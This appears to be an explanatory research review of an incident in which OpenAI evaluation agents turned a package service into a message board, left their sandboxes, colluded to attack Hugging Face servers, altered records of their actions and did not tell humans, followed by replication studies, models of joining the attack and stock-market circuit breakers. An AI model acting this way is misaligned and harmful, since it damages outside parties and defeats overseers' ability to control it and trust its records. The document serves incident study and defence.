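OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that measures how well models can attack software. In each task, the agent is given a vulnerability in a target program and has to use it to obtain a flag, a piece of data that proves the agent got in. From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, each in its own sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks to measure the models' full ability.

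Many of the tasks were broken by accident. Wijk and colleagues report that the benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be exploited through the named vulnerability. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the tasks, or 22%. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one.

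Part of that gap comes from differences in how long agents worked. An agent that solves its task stops, while one that can't solve it keeps looking for another way, and OpenAI found that agents with more time to reason were more likely to join the discussion. Most agents never joined. About 1,200 used the main shared channel, which is 6% of the total if OpenAI started 20,000 agents and less if it started more.

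### From a request for help to a mass attack

The sandboxes shared a weak point. All the agents downloaded software packages from the same internal service, and they could leave text there for others to read. Late on 8 July, an agent with an impossible task used the service to ask for ideas.

| Time (UTC) | What happened | Time since the first message |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July, 23:00 | The first message appears in the main shared channel | – |
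| 8 July, before midnight | An agent suggests a general way to produce the flag for any task, which others later confirm | Under 1 hour |
| 9 July, 02:00 | 53 agents have posted 1,188 messages | 3 hours |
| 10 July, 09:40 | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posts them | 35 hours |
| 11 July, 04:40 | The same agent gets a Hugging Face server to reveal private data | 54 hours |
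| 11 July, 08:00 to 09:00 | Agents join the attack at the fastest rate | 57 to 58 hours |
| 11 July, 16:00 | An agent runs its own commands on a Hugging Face server | 65 hours |
| 12 July, 01:30 | Many agents stop at the same moment | 74.5 hours |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents | 4 to 5 days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 7 to 8 days |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the attack to its own agents | 11 to 12 days |

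Over these days agents left their sandboxes and reached the open internet. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents altered some records of their own actions. By the end of 13 July the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents had taken part in the attack. According to OpenAI, its agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site.

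The channel's growth soon slowed. It had 53 active agents after three hours but only 76 after six. Numbers rose again on 10 and 11 July, when OpenAI launched more agents. Participation in the attack spread much faster than the channel had. About 20% of the agents on the channel were taking part when the first private data came out on 11 July, and the share then climbed past 90%. After one agent showed that a method worked and another reproduced it and posted the result, hundreds stopped their other work to join the attack.

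Many agents stopped at 01:30 on 12 July, including the most important coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed them, because no agent had mentioned that many were about to run out of budget, but they could not establish the cause. Activity had therefore fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face acted, although the remaining agents were still downloading source code early on 13 July.

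### Machine speed or missed warnings

The speed of the attack was a problem for Hugging Face. The break-in began early on a Saturday. The agents ran their first commands on a server less than 12 hours after the first leak of data, and they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers less than 13 hours after that.

OpenAI had much longer to respond, because the first message came 54 hours before the agents took any data from Hugging Face's server. A security alert got OpenAI's attention at 12:03 on 19 July, and staff began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. If they had responded as quickly to the first message, they would have begun stopping the evaluation about two days before the breach.

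That comparison is generous, because a stuck agent asking for help is far easier to overlook than the alert of 19 July, which came as agents were breaking into OpenAI's own systems. But OpenAI has since begun to monitor the agents' written reasoning much more widely, and says this monitoring would have paged its security team "more than a day before" the breach. Under its new rules, staff must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. If OpenAI is right about the monitoring and staff follow the rule, these changes could have allowed people to act in time.

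OpenAI made the statement about its own system, once it knew what to look for, and Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to check it. It also concerns only the alarm. OpenAI's staff had already seen parts of the problem three times:

- Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission during training.
- On 27 June, an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
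- On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had knocked the service out, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline that day, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

Staff noticed something each time, and on 5 July they acted within hours, but they made the wrong decision in between. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know that the message board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered. They treated the case as a software fault and repaired the software.

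The repair included installing a fresh copy of the service, which erased the old messages. A new channel appeared within about 19 hours of the first new agents starting work. The main model had trained during the weeks when agents were using the earlier message board. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded improvised communication, and deleting the messages did not remove the resulting tendency.

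OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents partly by chance. While investigating the separate break-in on its own systems, it found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its responsibility when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face already had.

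So machine speed explains how far the agents got over one weekend, but not why they were still running by then.

### A shortcut around a check that did not exist

Within hours of the first message, the agents could cheat more simply, by producing the flag for any task without attacking the target. But they didn't trust this method, because they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded from it that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. Agents that had already seen their flag called themselves "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to find where it first appeared in their transcripts. Some agents warned newcomers not to look at their flags.

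OpenAI's scorer made no such check. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had. Attacking Hugging Face to get round the check could therefore gain them nothing.

The agents went to Hugging Face for clues about this obstacle. The site hosts datasets from many AI evaluations, and they hoped that records of earlier ExploitGym runs would show how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several labels per agent.

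| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for about 60 of the 100, and solutions or records for about 30. OpenAI instead describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the labels carefully, and they admit that the two motives are hard to tell apart, so the disagreement remains open. The motive matters for prevention. If the agents mostly wanted solutions, keeping solutions off the internet would have removed much of the temptation. If they mostly wanted to understand the scorer,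 a plain description of how it worked might have kept them away from Hugging Face, although they would then probably have submitted their forged flags and ruined the test.

No motive in the table involves harming Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved with some caution.

The instructions had told the agents to use only the named vulnerability and warned that anything else would fail. In Gomez's trial, agents cheated much less often when a written rule forbade it. Here the warning seems to have led many agents to look for a way to hide their cheating. This may be because Gomez's tasks had valid solutions, whereas an agent with an impossible ExploitGym task could obey the rule only by failing.

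### How the agents organised the work

The agent that posted the first message was in charge for about ten hours, until another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget of computing time. The first agent handed over its notes, and its successor sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. These made up about 20% of all assignments on 9 July and about 5% by 11 July, when coordinators of the attack had taken over much of the delegating. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that traced back to the successor.

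That is a lot of influence for one agent, but most of the 30 had no such link. Many picked a part of the work that looked useful. An operator could probably have slowed the group by removing the main coordinators early. It is uncertain whether others would have replaced them, because many ordinary agents stopped at the same moment as the coordinators on 12 July.

The agents also invented rules for working together. An agent could ask the others to hold off using a shared resource, or could veto a plan. Agents often, but not always, followed these rules. In one case an agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name on 13 July, at least 19 agents began signing messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them.

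#### Runs given up for the group

Some experiments could ruin the run of the agent that tried them. For instance, an agent stops when it submits its answer, so it can't see how the scorer behaves afterwards. The group therefore recruited volunteers from among the agents that were close to the end of their budgets. These agents left behind small programs that would send information to the channel after they had stopped, and one of the programs revealed part of the command that started the scorer.

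Other volunteers crashed their own sandboxes. In an early case, an agent agreed to try to force a reset and never reported back. After ten minutes, the others warned everyone not to repeat the test. Recruiters sometimes applied pressure, and one told a hesitant agent to honour its commitment because the result would save "hundreds" of others.

Agents seem to have been most generous when they believed they had little to lose. Some used the word "altruism" in their reasoning, but many volunteers were "poisoned" and thought they had already failed. One with a very large budget left judged its own prospects to be "already near zero" before it agreed. The agent that had first proposed the experiments on the scorer backed out of its own attempt because it thought the risk to its task outweighed the benefit to the others.

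The group learned things that no agent could have learned alone, but by 13 July it still hadn't found a general way past the imagined check. Wijk and colleagues can't say how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction, because the incident had no matched control. Later attempts to reproduce the incident provide some evidence on this.

### Agents that refused, and agents that kept quiet

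Of the 533 agents that had been on the channel for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in, some perhaps only briefly. This rate doesn't generalise to all agents, because these had found an unauthorised channel and stayed on it, and most were already trying to cheat.

The agents generally knew that the attack went beyond their task. One reasoned that Hugging Face was out of bounds, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out. Another carried on but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's servers. A third asked the group for permission to email the owner of a private dataset. The agent that had posted the stolen credentials the day before the mass attack vetoed the email because it would amount to manipulating a real person.

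The agent that wanted to send the email asked first and accepted the answer, so the email never went out. Refusing to join the attack did not stop it, because hundreds of other agents were willing to take part and anyone on the channel could copy the methods.

No agent told a human what was happening. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. Some of these agents decided that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to report and didn't look for one. Gomez found that a reporting tool combined with a written policy greatly reduced cheating by single agents. The agents in this attack had no obvious equivalent, so their failure to report is weak evidence of what they would have done with one.

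### Separate tasks, but mostly one model

Each agent had its own task and score, and passing one task did not improve another agent's score. In that narrow sense, the 1,200 agents had 1,200 objectives, apart from some duplicates. But the objectives all had the same form, and no agent had to lose for another to win. A general way to fool the scorer would have helped every agent with an impossible task. Rival sellers, by contrast, can gain by taking each other's customers. Here an agent's interests conflicted with the group's mainly when an agent had to risk its own run.

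The agents were also very similar. About 95% of them ran on a single research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents through an official tool, and it believes this training led to the improvised channels. One OpenAI researcher suggested to Wijk and colleagues that agents may have followed one another's requests because they had learned to do so in training.

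Some of what happened looks like correlated failure. The agent that started the main channel didn't know that others had set up a different one several hours earlier. Two agents separately invented personal mailboxes. The mistaken belief about the scorer could also have arisen separately in many agents, since they were the same model reading the same paper.

Other parts required interaction between agents. Later agents copied the mailboxes after seeing them in use. One agent found the Hugging Face credentials, and hundreds of agents could use them only because it had posted them. Without a shared channel, many of the same agents would probably still have tried to cheat, but 700 of them could not have attacked together.

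This was collusion as Hammond and colleagues use the term, meaning cooperation that people did not want. It is good evidence of what near-copies of one model can do when they face the same obstacle and have learned to work together, but much weaker evidence about agents from different companies whose principals want different things.

### What the investigators could and could not check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and agreed with the company on seven questions to investigate. Six closely matched questions they had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the agents' behaviour. OpenAI set the dates and could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed them to quote at most thirty passages of raw reasoning, so they paraphrased others. They state that OpenAI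 removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future and that this affected some of their judgement calls, but they stand by their findings.

The extra visits made a large difference. On the second visit, they had only transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, and these covered about 30% of the relevant activity. The final set covers a little over 90% of the activity on the main channel. They did not learn until the third visit that agents had succeeded in altering records.

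The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made errors that they missed for some time, and its analysis tended to favor the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had used a misleading description to disguise a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. The basic sequence of events is more reliable than the findings about motives and deception, because OpenAI's and Hugging Face's own records support much of it.

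The two reports also disagree on some facts. Wijk and colleagues write that the agent that found the Hugging Face credentials had two working ones, while OpenAI counts 14. The discrepancy doesn't change the overall account of the attack, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact figures.

Critics have focused more on OpenAI's conduct than on the agents'. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the signals the company missed or did not act on. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) finds serious gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance, and adds that the company's report leaves open what standards the industry should adopt. The decisions of 27 June and 5 July support both assessments.

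Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI gave the outside investigators a narrow window, 7 to 13 July. Their formal scope began on 26 June, but they saw only one transcript from before 7 July. Their work did not cover the earlier message boards, the handling of the warnings or the later break-in at OpenAI itself. The public has to rely almost entirely on OpenAI's own account of why nobody stopped the agents sooner.

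## Replications and models of the Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face happened once, and several possible causes were present together. The agents had impossible tasks, ran mostly on one model that OpenAI had trained to collaborate, and could all write to one package service. Their transcripts show that they used the service to ask for help, but not what they would have done without it. To find out, researchers need to compare matched runs with and without the service, and to repeat both because a language model can act differently each time.

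### Rebuilding incidents with a control

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, apply this method to public reports of failures by AI agents. Their system, ROGUE-AI, treats each report as a claim that a particular hazard caused the harm. It rebuilds the situation offline, once with the hazard and once without, and runs current models in both versions. The estimated effect is the difference between the two harm rates:

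effect = Pr(harm | hazard present) − Pr(harm | hazard removed).

In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes. The report attributes the deletion to a database that development work shared with the live site. In the rebuilt version of the incident, an agent wipes 1,206 live records if it runs the tests to check its bug fix. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. Across five models, agents wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. The rate varied by model, and GPT-5.6-luna never wiped the records in 60 repeated sessions.

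Code determines whether harm occurred, because agents do not reliably report it. Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

Across 108 replications of 96 incidents, the five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and at most 1% of sessions without it. Wang and colleagues also report reproducing the harm in 89% of the replications, but that measure is more generous. Only 57 of the 108 replications produced any harm in the main runs, and 32 passed the statistical test. Most of the remaining successes came from older or weaker models, so they involve mistakes that current models may no longer make.

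### Seventy agents and a message board

Wang and colleagues tested only the first step of the attack on Hugging Face, in which a stuck agent asks others for help, because an offline test could not reproduce the whole attack. They ran 70 copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, in separate containers on an offline network. Half of the agents lacked the decryption key they needed to finish their task, and were told in a note that it had gone to another agent by mistake. The configuration listed a message board, and no rule forbade sending messages.

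Of the 35 agents without a key, 11 posted a request for it, and all 35 read other agents' posts. The first request came 62 seconds after the first agent started. In the matched control, the same line listed a read-only mirror instead, and none of the 70 agents posted, although the board was still running.

This is good evidence that listing the board mattered, though it is weaker than the number of agents suggests. The statistical test (p = 0.0003) treats every agent as independent, but the agents could read one another's posts, so one early request may have prompted several of the others. Repeating the whole run many times would give a better estimate of how often agents come to use a board.

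It is also debatable whether the 11 agents did anything wrong. Each knew that another agent had its key, and nobody had told it not to ask. The breach was clearer in a version whose prompt forbade messages to other workers, where 39 of the 50 agents without a key still posted. That rate was 78%, compared with 31% without the rule, but the rule may not have caused the increase. This version also had 100 agents instead of 70, and it included a sentence about scoring that is absent from the reports of the real incident. A run with 100 agents and the scoring sentence but no rule would show the rule's effect.

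Across the runs, none of the 233 agents that held keys opened the board, so no agent got help. In the July incident, agents answered one another, and their answers drew in others. The test can therefore show how agents start to use a channel, but it produced no feedback loop whose gain could be measured. The test agents also had a ready-made message board, whereas the agents in the incident had to turn a package service into one.

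### How often groups of agents appear in the catalogue

Wang and colleagues chose their replications from a catalogue of 199 eligible incidents, which they drew from 253 public reports since January 2025. AI labellers assigned each incident to a single setting and put 8 of the 199 (4%) under multi-agent systems. The true share is probably higher, because an incident involving many agents may be filed under another setting. For instance, the attack on Hugging Face would also fit under companies' own evaluations, a setting with 30 incidents.

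Most of the 72 incidents that caused harm in actual use came from ordinary mistakes, and 62 had no attacker. The most common harm was data loss, with 32 cases. In 23 cases the agent acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong database, and in 21 it took a drastic step for which a person would have needed approval. Prompt injection accounted for only 2 of the 72 incidents, although it made up 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on products.

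Unusual incidents are more likely to be reported publicly, and nobody knows how many agents ran without incident, so these counts are not failure rates. They suggest that group failures are still a small part of reported harm. However, when Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce such failures, seven of the nine multi-agent replications passed the statistical test. In one, GPT-5.6-luna caused a shared workspace to leak account balances in 20 of 30 sessions and in none of 60 control sessions.

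### Warnings about the consequence

To learn why agents made the reported mistakes, Wang and colleagues changed one element of the situation at a time. For each model they used the 7 to 11 replications it had failed most often, so the harm rates before any change are high by design.

| Change | Sessions with harm, range across the five models |
|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
| Irrelevant note after each tool output | 83–98% |
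| Rule repeated in the user's message | 67–80% |
| Safe method available but not mentioned in the task | 67–100% |
| Note that states the hazard | 58–82% |
| Safe method named in the task | 17–60% |
| Note that states the hazard and its consequence | 2.5–62% |

The best result was 1 harmful session in 40, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the last kind of note. In the Replit case, that note was a warning that the tests would drop the live database. An irrelevant note of the same length made almost no difference, so the content of the warning mattered. The rows for rules and safe methods are less comparable, because some replications had no rule or safe method to mention.

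Such a warning requires someone to know about the hazard beforehand, and it helps mainly when the agent has overlooked the hazard. In 42 of the 208 harmful sessions that Wang and colleagues examined step by step, the agent kept choosing the harmful action, and no single change, including a warning just before that action, halved the harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face generally knew that it was out of bounds, so a similar warning might have done little to stop them.

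### A reproduction in four steps

*OpenAI-HuggingFace* (Slocum, Palan and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt more of the attack, but with less control over its causes. It divided the attack into four steps: misusing a shared service, asking other agents for help, sharing methods, and using a shared method to reach outside systems. Each step had a separate test, and the study ran 64 trials with up to nine models.

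Attempts to cheat were nearly universal. In the first test, the agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from online files but had no internet access. GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, tried to get around the restriction in all 64 trials. It expressed doubts about hacking in only two trials, and went ahead in both, but in 47 it expressed concern that making up the missing data would be wrong.

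Requests for help were much harder to produce. In this test, a file was missing and scripted notes suggested that other agents had similar files. Agents asked for help far more often after Slocum and colleagues added one line to the instructions saying the agent had been trained to collaborate. This fits OpenAI's belief that collaboration training led its agents to improvise communication channels. But telling a model that it was trained to collaborate is a crude substitute for actually training it, and the agent may have taken the line as permission to ask.

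Newer models may also reason about other agents more often. In the third test, GLM 5.2 did so in 2% of trials, while its successor, GLM 5.3, did so in 92% and often shared what it had found. A company could therefore change how its agents behave as a group just by updating the model.

Several features of the set-up limit these results:

- Each trial had one real agent, and a program supplied the others' notes. The agent could react to the notes, but nobody could react to the agent.
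- The rate of requests for help depended strongly on what the notes contained. Slocum and colleagues do not know what the real agents had read and consider this the likeliest place where their version is unfaithful.
- The environments were simpler than OpenAI's. With fewer things to try, an agent may be more likely to do what the researchers are looking for.
- Safety filters prevented consistent testing of the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models.
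- Some agents read the code that scored them, worked out that a request for help would count, and changed their behaviour to match. The researchers excluded these trials from the results for that step.
- Agents often suspected a test, most commonly one of whether they would invent data.

The tasks were also impossible in every trial, so without a solvable control, the results can't show how much the impossibility contributed to the near-universal cheating.

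Slocum and colleagues then asked an AI auditor to invent scenarios that would produce the same behaviour, given only a general description of each step. It succeeded with all four steps, but the request for help took far more attempts than the others. When a reviewing agent suggested improvements after each round, the compute needed to produce the request for help with 80% probability fell by a factor of 2.2. Such a search can show that a behaviour is possible before an incident occurs, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use.

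### A threshold for attacking

*Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) mathematically models how agents decide whether to join an attack, which neither experiment tested with hundreds of agents. In a mean field game, each agent responds to the crowd as a whole instead of to particular individuals.

The agents on the board could already forge their flags, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got them. Graber points out that they had read the benchmark's paper correctly, since the published version of the test does include such a check. In the model, an agent attacks in the hope of changing the record of how it got its flag, and risks being caught and scoring zero. The formula uses six quantities:

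- π is the agent's belief, between 0 and 1, that the scorer checks how it got the flag.
- η is the hazard the agent expects, meaning the rate at which attackers get caught.
- ψ is the rate at which a lone attacker can fix its own record.
- a measures how much each attacker speeds up the search for a method that works for everyone.
- ε is the weight the agent gives to the group's benefit.
- M is the largest share of the agents that are on the board at once. In July it was 572 of 1,206, or 47%.

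If the scorer checks, an agent with a forged flag scores zero anyway, so it has nothing to lose by attacking and may gain. If the scorer doesn't check, the agent already has a passing score and an attack only puts it at risk. Attacking is worthwhile when the first consideration outweighs the second:

π(ψ + εaM) > (1 − π)η.

Adding πη to both sides gives π(η + ψ + εaM) > η, so the threshold belief is

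π** = η / (η + ψ + εaM).

If every agent's belief is at or below π**, nobody attacks. Above it, at least some agents will attack if they are on the board at the right time, but not necessarily all of them. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Situation | η | ψ | εaM | Threshold π** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.60 |
| A discovery makes records easier to change | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
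| Agents expect to be caught more often | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.75 |
| Nobody can change the records | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

An agent that thinks a check is 50% likely does not attack at the starting point but does after the discovery. In the last row, no agent attacks if it has any doubt about the check. Graber admits that this result is close to true by definition, because attacking has no other benefit in the model. Most of the 100 real agents whose motives Greenblatt, Cotra and Wijk examined also wanted solutions or records of other attempts, so protecting each agent's own records might not have stopped them all.

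### Why so many agents joined at once

In Graber's basic model, having more attackers discourages others from joining, at least over the range that matters. More attackers make it more likely that one of them will soon find a method everyone can use, so the others have more reason to wait and let them take the risk. This result runs against the obvious explanation for why most of the crowd joined within a day on 11 July, which is that the attackers encouraged one another, as in a bank run.

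The basic model does not match the July data well. For about 32 hours, roughly 22% of the agents on the board were attacking. The share then rose to 92% in about 13 hours. Agents posted six important discoveries, two during the flat stretch and four around the rise.

Graber got a much closer match by adding the times of these discoveries to the model and giving the agents different beliefs. Each discovery doubles ψ, which lowers the threshold and brings in another group of agents. In the most informative version, the threshold falls from 0.91 to 0.135. Agents with beliefs above 0.91 attack from the start, those below 0.135 never do, and the rest join as the discoveries are made. In this version a is zero, so the attackers have no effect on one another, but the model still matches five of the six features of the data that Graber set out to explain.

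The good fit is partly a result of the inputs. The discovery times largely determine when the rise happens, and nobody measured the agents' beliefs, so Graber could choose whichever spread of beliefs fitted best. The model's typical error in the share of agents that had attacked is about 0.02, compared with 0.043 for a plain S-shaped curve, but the curve did not use the discovery times.

The model fits the data without assuming that seeing others join made an agent more likely to join. The shared board remains essential to the explanation, because the agents learned of the discoveries from it. Encouragement may still have played some part, since at least one agent gave its peers' participation as a reason to continue.

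The model cannot generate the discoveries themselves. When Graber made a discovery depend on the number of attackers, it typically came 11 hours after the jump in participation that it was supposed to cause. In July, about a dozen coordinating agents and their helpers made the breakthroughs, and the model cannot represent such leaders because its agents are interchangeable. Participation in the version above also levels off too low, at about 83% instead of 92%.

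### A simulation of controls

*Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (Ozer, Erenay and Berber, 2026) compares security controls using a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. In the simulation, an incident requires the agent to take a shortcut, leave its sandbox, gain usable access, keep it and avoid detection, in that order. In 100,000 runs for each set of controls, incidents occurred in 2.5% of runs with weak controls, 1.9% with strong network isolation alone, 1.1% with strong monitoring alone and 0.3% with all controls strong.

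Ozer and colleagues chose the inputs by judgement and warn that the percentages have no meaning outside the model. The ranking also mostly follows from their assumptions. Stronger controls lower risk in the model, so strengthening all of them was bound to give the best result. The ranking stayed the same in 300 rounds in which they changed every coefficient by up to 25%, but changes of that size can't make a helpful control harmful. Agent capability had the strongest influence on risk, which is unsurprising because it affects four of the five events, while monitoring affects two and isolation only one.

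The simulation also leaves out interaction, because each run is separate. Even at 0.3% per run, 1,200 independent runs would have a 97% chance of at least one incident. Agents in the same evaluation would share weaknesses and methods, so the real chance of an incident could be quite different.

### Where the four studies agree and clash

The two experiments and the July data all link improper behaviour to being stuck. Slocum and colleagues saw almost universal cheating on impossible tasks. In the test by Wang and colleagues, agents without a key posted requests while those with one never opened the board. Graber's explanation for this difference is that an agent that can solve its task honestly risks losing a good score by reading the board, while a stuck agent has no score to lose.

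Nearly a third of the stuck agents asked for help in one experiment, but agents in the other rarely did until the researchers added the line about collaboration. The tasks may explain the difference, since agents in the first experiment knew that another agent had exactly what they needed, while those in the second had only hints. The experiments also used different models, so neither rate is a good guide to how often the next system would ask for help.

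The findings on peer influence conflict less than they seem to. Interest in other agents made the models more likely to share methods, whereas Graber found that mutual encouragement was not needed to explain why agents joined the attack later. An experiment could test this by showing two groups of agents the same discoveries and telling only one group how many agents had joined.

The sharpest disagreement is about whether better monitoring reduces risk. Ozer and colleagues assume it does, but in Graber's model the effect depends on what the agents expect the monitoring to catch. If they expect it to catch the attack itself, η rises and fewer attack, but if they expect it to catch a forged answer, π rises and more of them have a reason to attack. An operator who tightened only the checks for forged answers could therefore make an attack more likely, unless the agents had no way to alter the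 records those checks relied on. Neither experiment tested this prediction.

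## Which safeguards have been tested, and what authorities require

Much of the evidence on how to interrupt a feedback loop comes from stock exchanges, because they used automatic stops long before anyone used AI agents. The evidence includes two cases in which the stops may have made matters worse.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker that halts trading after a large price move gives buyers time to return, as the five-second pause seems to have done in the 2010 flash crash, but it doesn't lower the loop gain.

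After that crash, US regulators introduced limit up-limit down, a rule that pauses trading in individual shares and funds. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) describes the rule. Each security has a band around its recent average price. If the best buying or selling price stays at the edge of the band for more than 15 seconds, trading in that security stops on every US exchange for at least five minutes. For heavily traded securities, the band is 5% either way for most of the day and 10% in the first 15 minutes.

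The new rule was not clearly better than the single-stock circuit breakers it replaced. SEC staff found that exchanges cancelled clearly mistaken trades at least as often as before. Trading pauses became rarer in the most heavily traded securities but more frequent in the others.

#### 1,278 halts in one day

On 24 August 2015, fears about the Chinese economy led to heavy selling around the world. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) records that the E-mini fell 5%, the most its own limit allowed, before US stock exchanges opened. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports 1,278 trading halts that day in 327 exchange-traded products, most of which are funds that hold a basket of shares.

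The traders who normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds can't do so reliably if either the fund or those shares aren't trading. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, fund prices plunged while New York Stock Exchange safeguards delayed the opening of nearly half the shares the funds held.

The halts also hindered the recovery. BlackRock's *US Equity Market Structure* (2015) counts 773 halts for rising prices and 505 for falling ones. BlackRock sells such funds and has an interest in blaming the market's rules, but *Key Findings On SEC’s Aug. 24 Data Dump* (Nadig, 2015) also reports that 60% of the halts came while prices were climbing back from their lows. A breaker that responds to any large price move can halt trading during a recovery as well as during a runaway fall.

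How much harm the halts did is uncertain. Gerig and Murphy found that funds with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely to have their trading paused as those with the smallest. Funds that moved most closely with the S&P 500 were 21 times as likely to be paused as those that moved least with it. Many of these funds would have swung sharply without the halts, so the halts were partly a result of the volatility. A fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 also had extreme swings, although its shares were not listed on the New York exchange.

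#### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced a circuit breaker for its whole stock market on 1 January 2016. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 share index moved 5% from the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%.

*Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, reports that on 4 January 2016, the first trading day of the year, the index reached the 5% limit at 1:12 p.m. and the 7% limit at 1:33 p.m., within seven minutes of reopening. It gives times of 9:42 and 9:58 a.m. for 7 January, when the market traded for only about 13 minutes. The authorities suspended the breaker that evening. Shanghai share prices had by then fallen 12% since the end of December, according to *Weekly Review 1/2016* from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies.

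The likely mechanism is a magnet effect. Investors who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it starts, even if they would otherwise have waited. Their sales push the price closer to the limit, which gives others a reason to sell sooner, so the breaker adds its own feedback loop.

Jian and colleagues tested for this effect in second-by-second records of index futures, though the breaker was triggered on only two days. Sudden price jumps became more likely as the index approached a limit. They found no such link in a control period with a similarly large fall but no breaker. Demand for immediate trades also rose near the limit, while the supply of standing orders did not. However, the price was no more likely to fall from one moment to the next, and ordinary volatility stayed about the same.

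China's securities regulator said the circuit breaker had done more harm than good but was not the main cause of the slump, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016). Analysts told Fortune that the limits were too low and too close together. The US market-wide limits are 7%, 13% and 20%. In March 2020, US shares hit the first limit on four days but never reached the second. The two markets differ in many other ways, but wider spacing leaves more room for prices to settle after trading resumes.

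Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, also conclude that the halts failed to stabilise the market, and note that individual investors dominate it. AI agents might anticipate a halt better than those investors did. A company could keep the limit secret from its own agents, but they could learn it by triggering it a few times.

### Auctions that take away the reward for speed

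Another approach is to make speed less valuable, so firms have less reason to build agents that outpace people. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposes that exchanges replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, for example one every tenth of a second.

Suppose a dealer offers to sell a share for $100.00, and news then makes it worth $100.10. Ten fast traders try to buy at the old price while the dealer tries to cancel the offer. If the exchange handles messages one at a time and all eleven are equally fast, the dealer's message arrives first only one time in eleven. Otherwise, the trader whose message arrives first makes 10 cents, so being slightly faster than everyone else is profitable.

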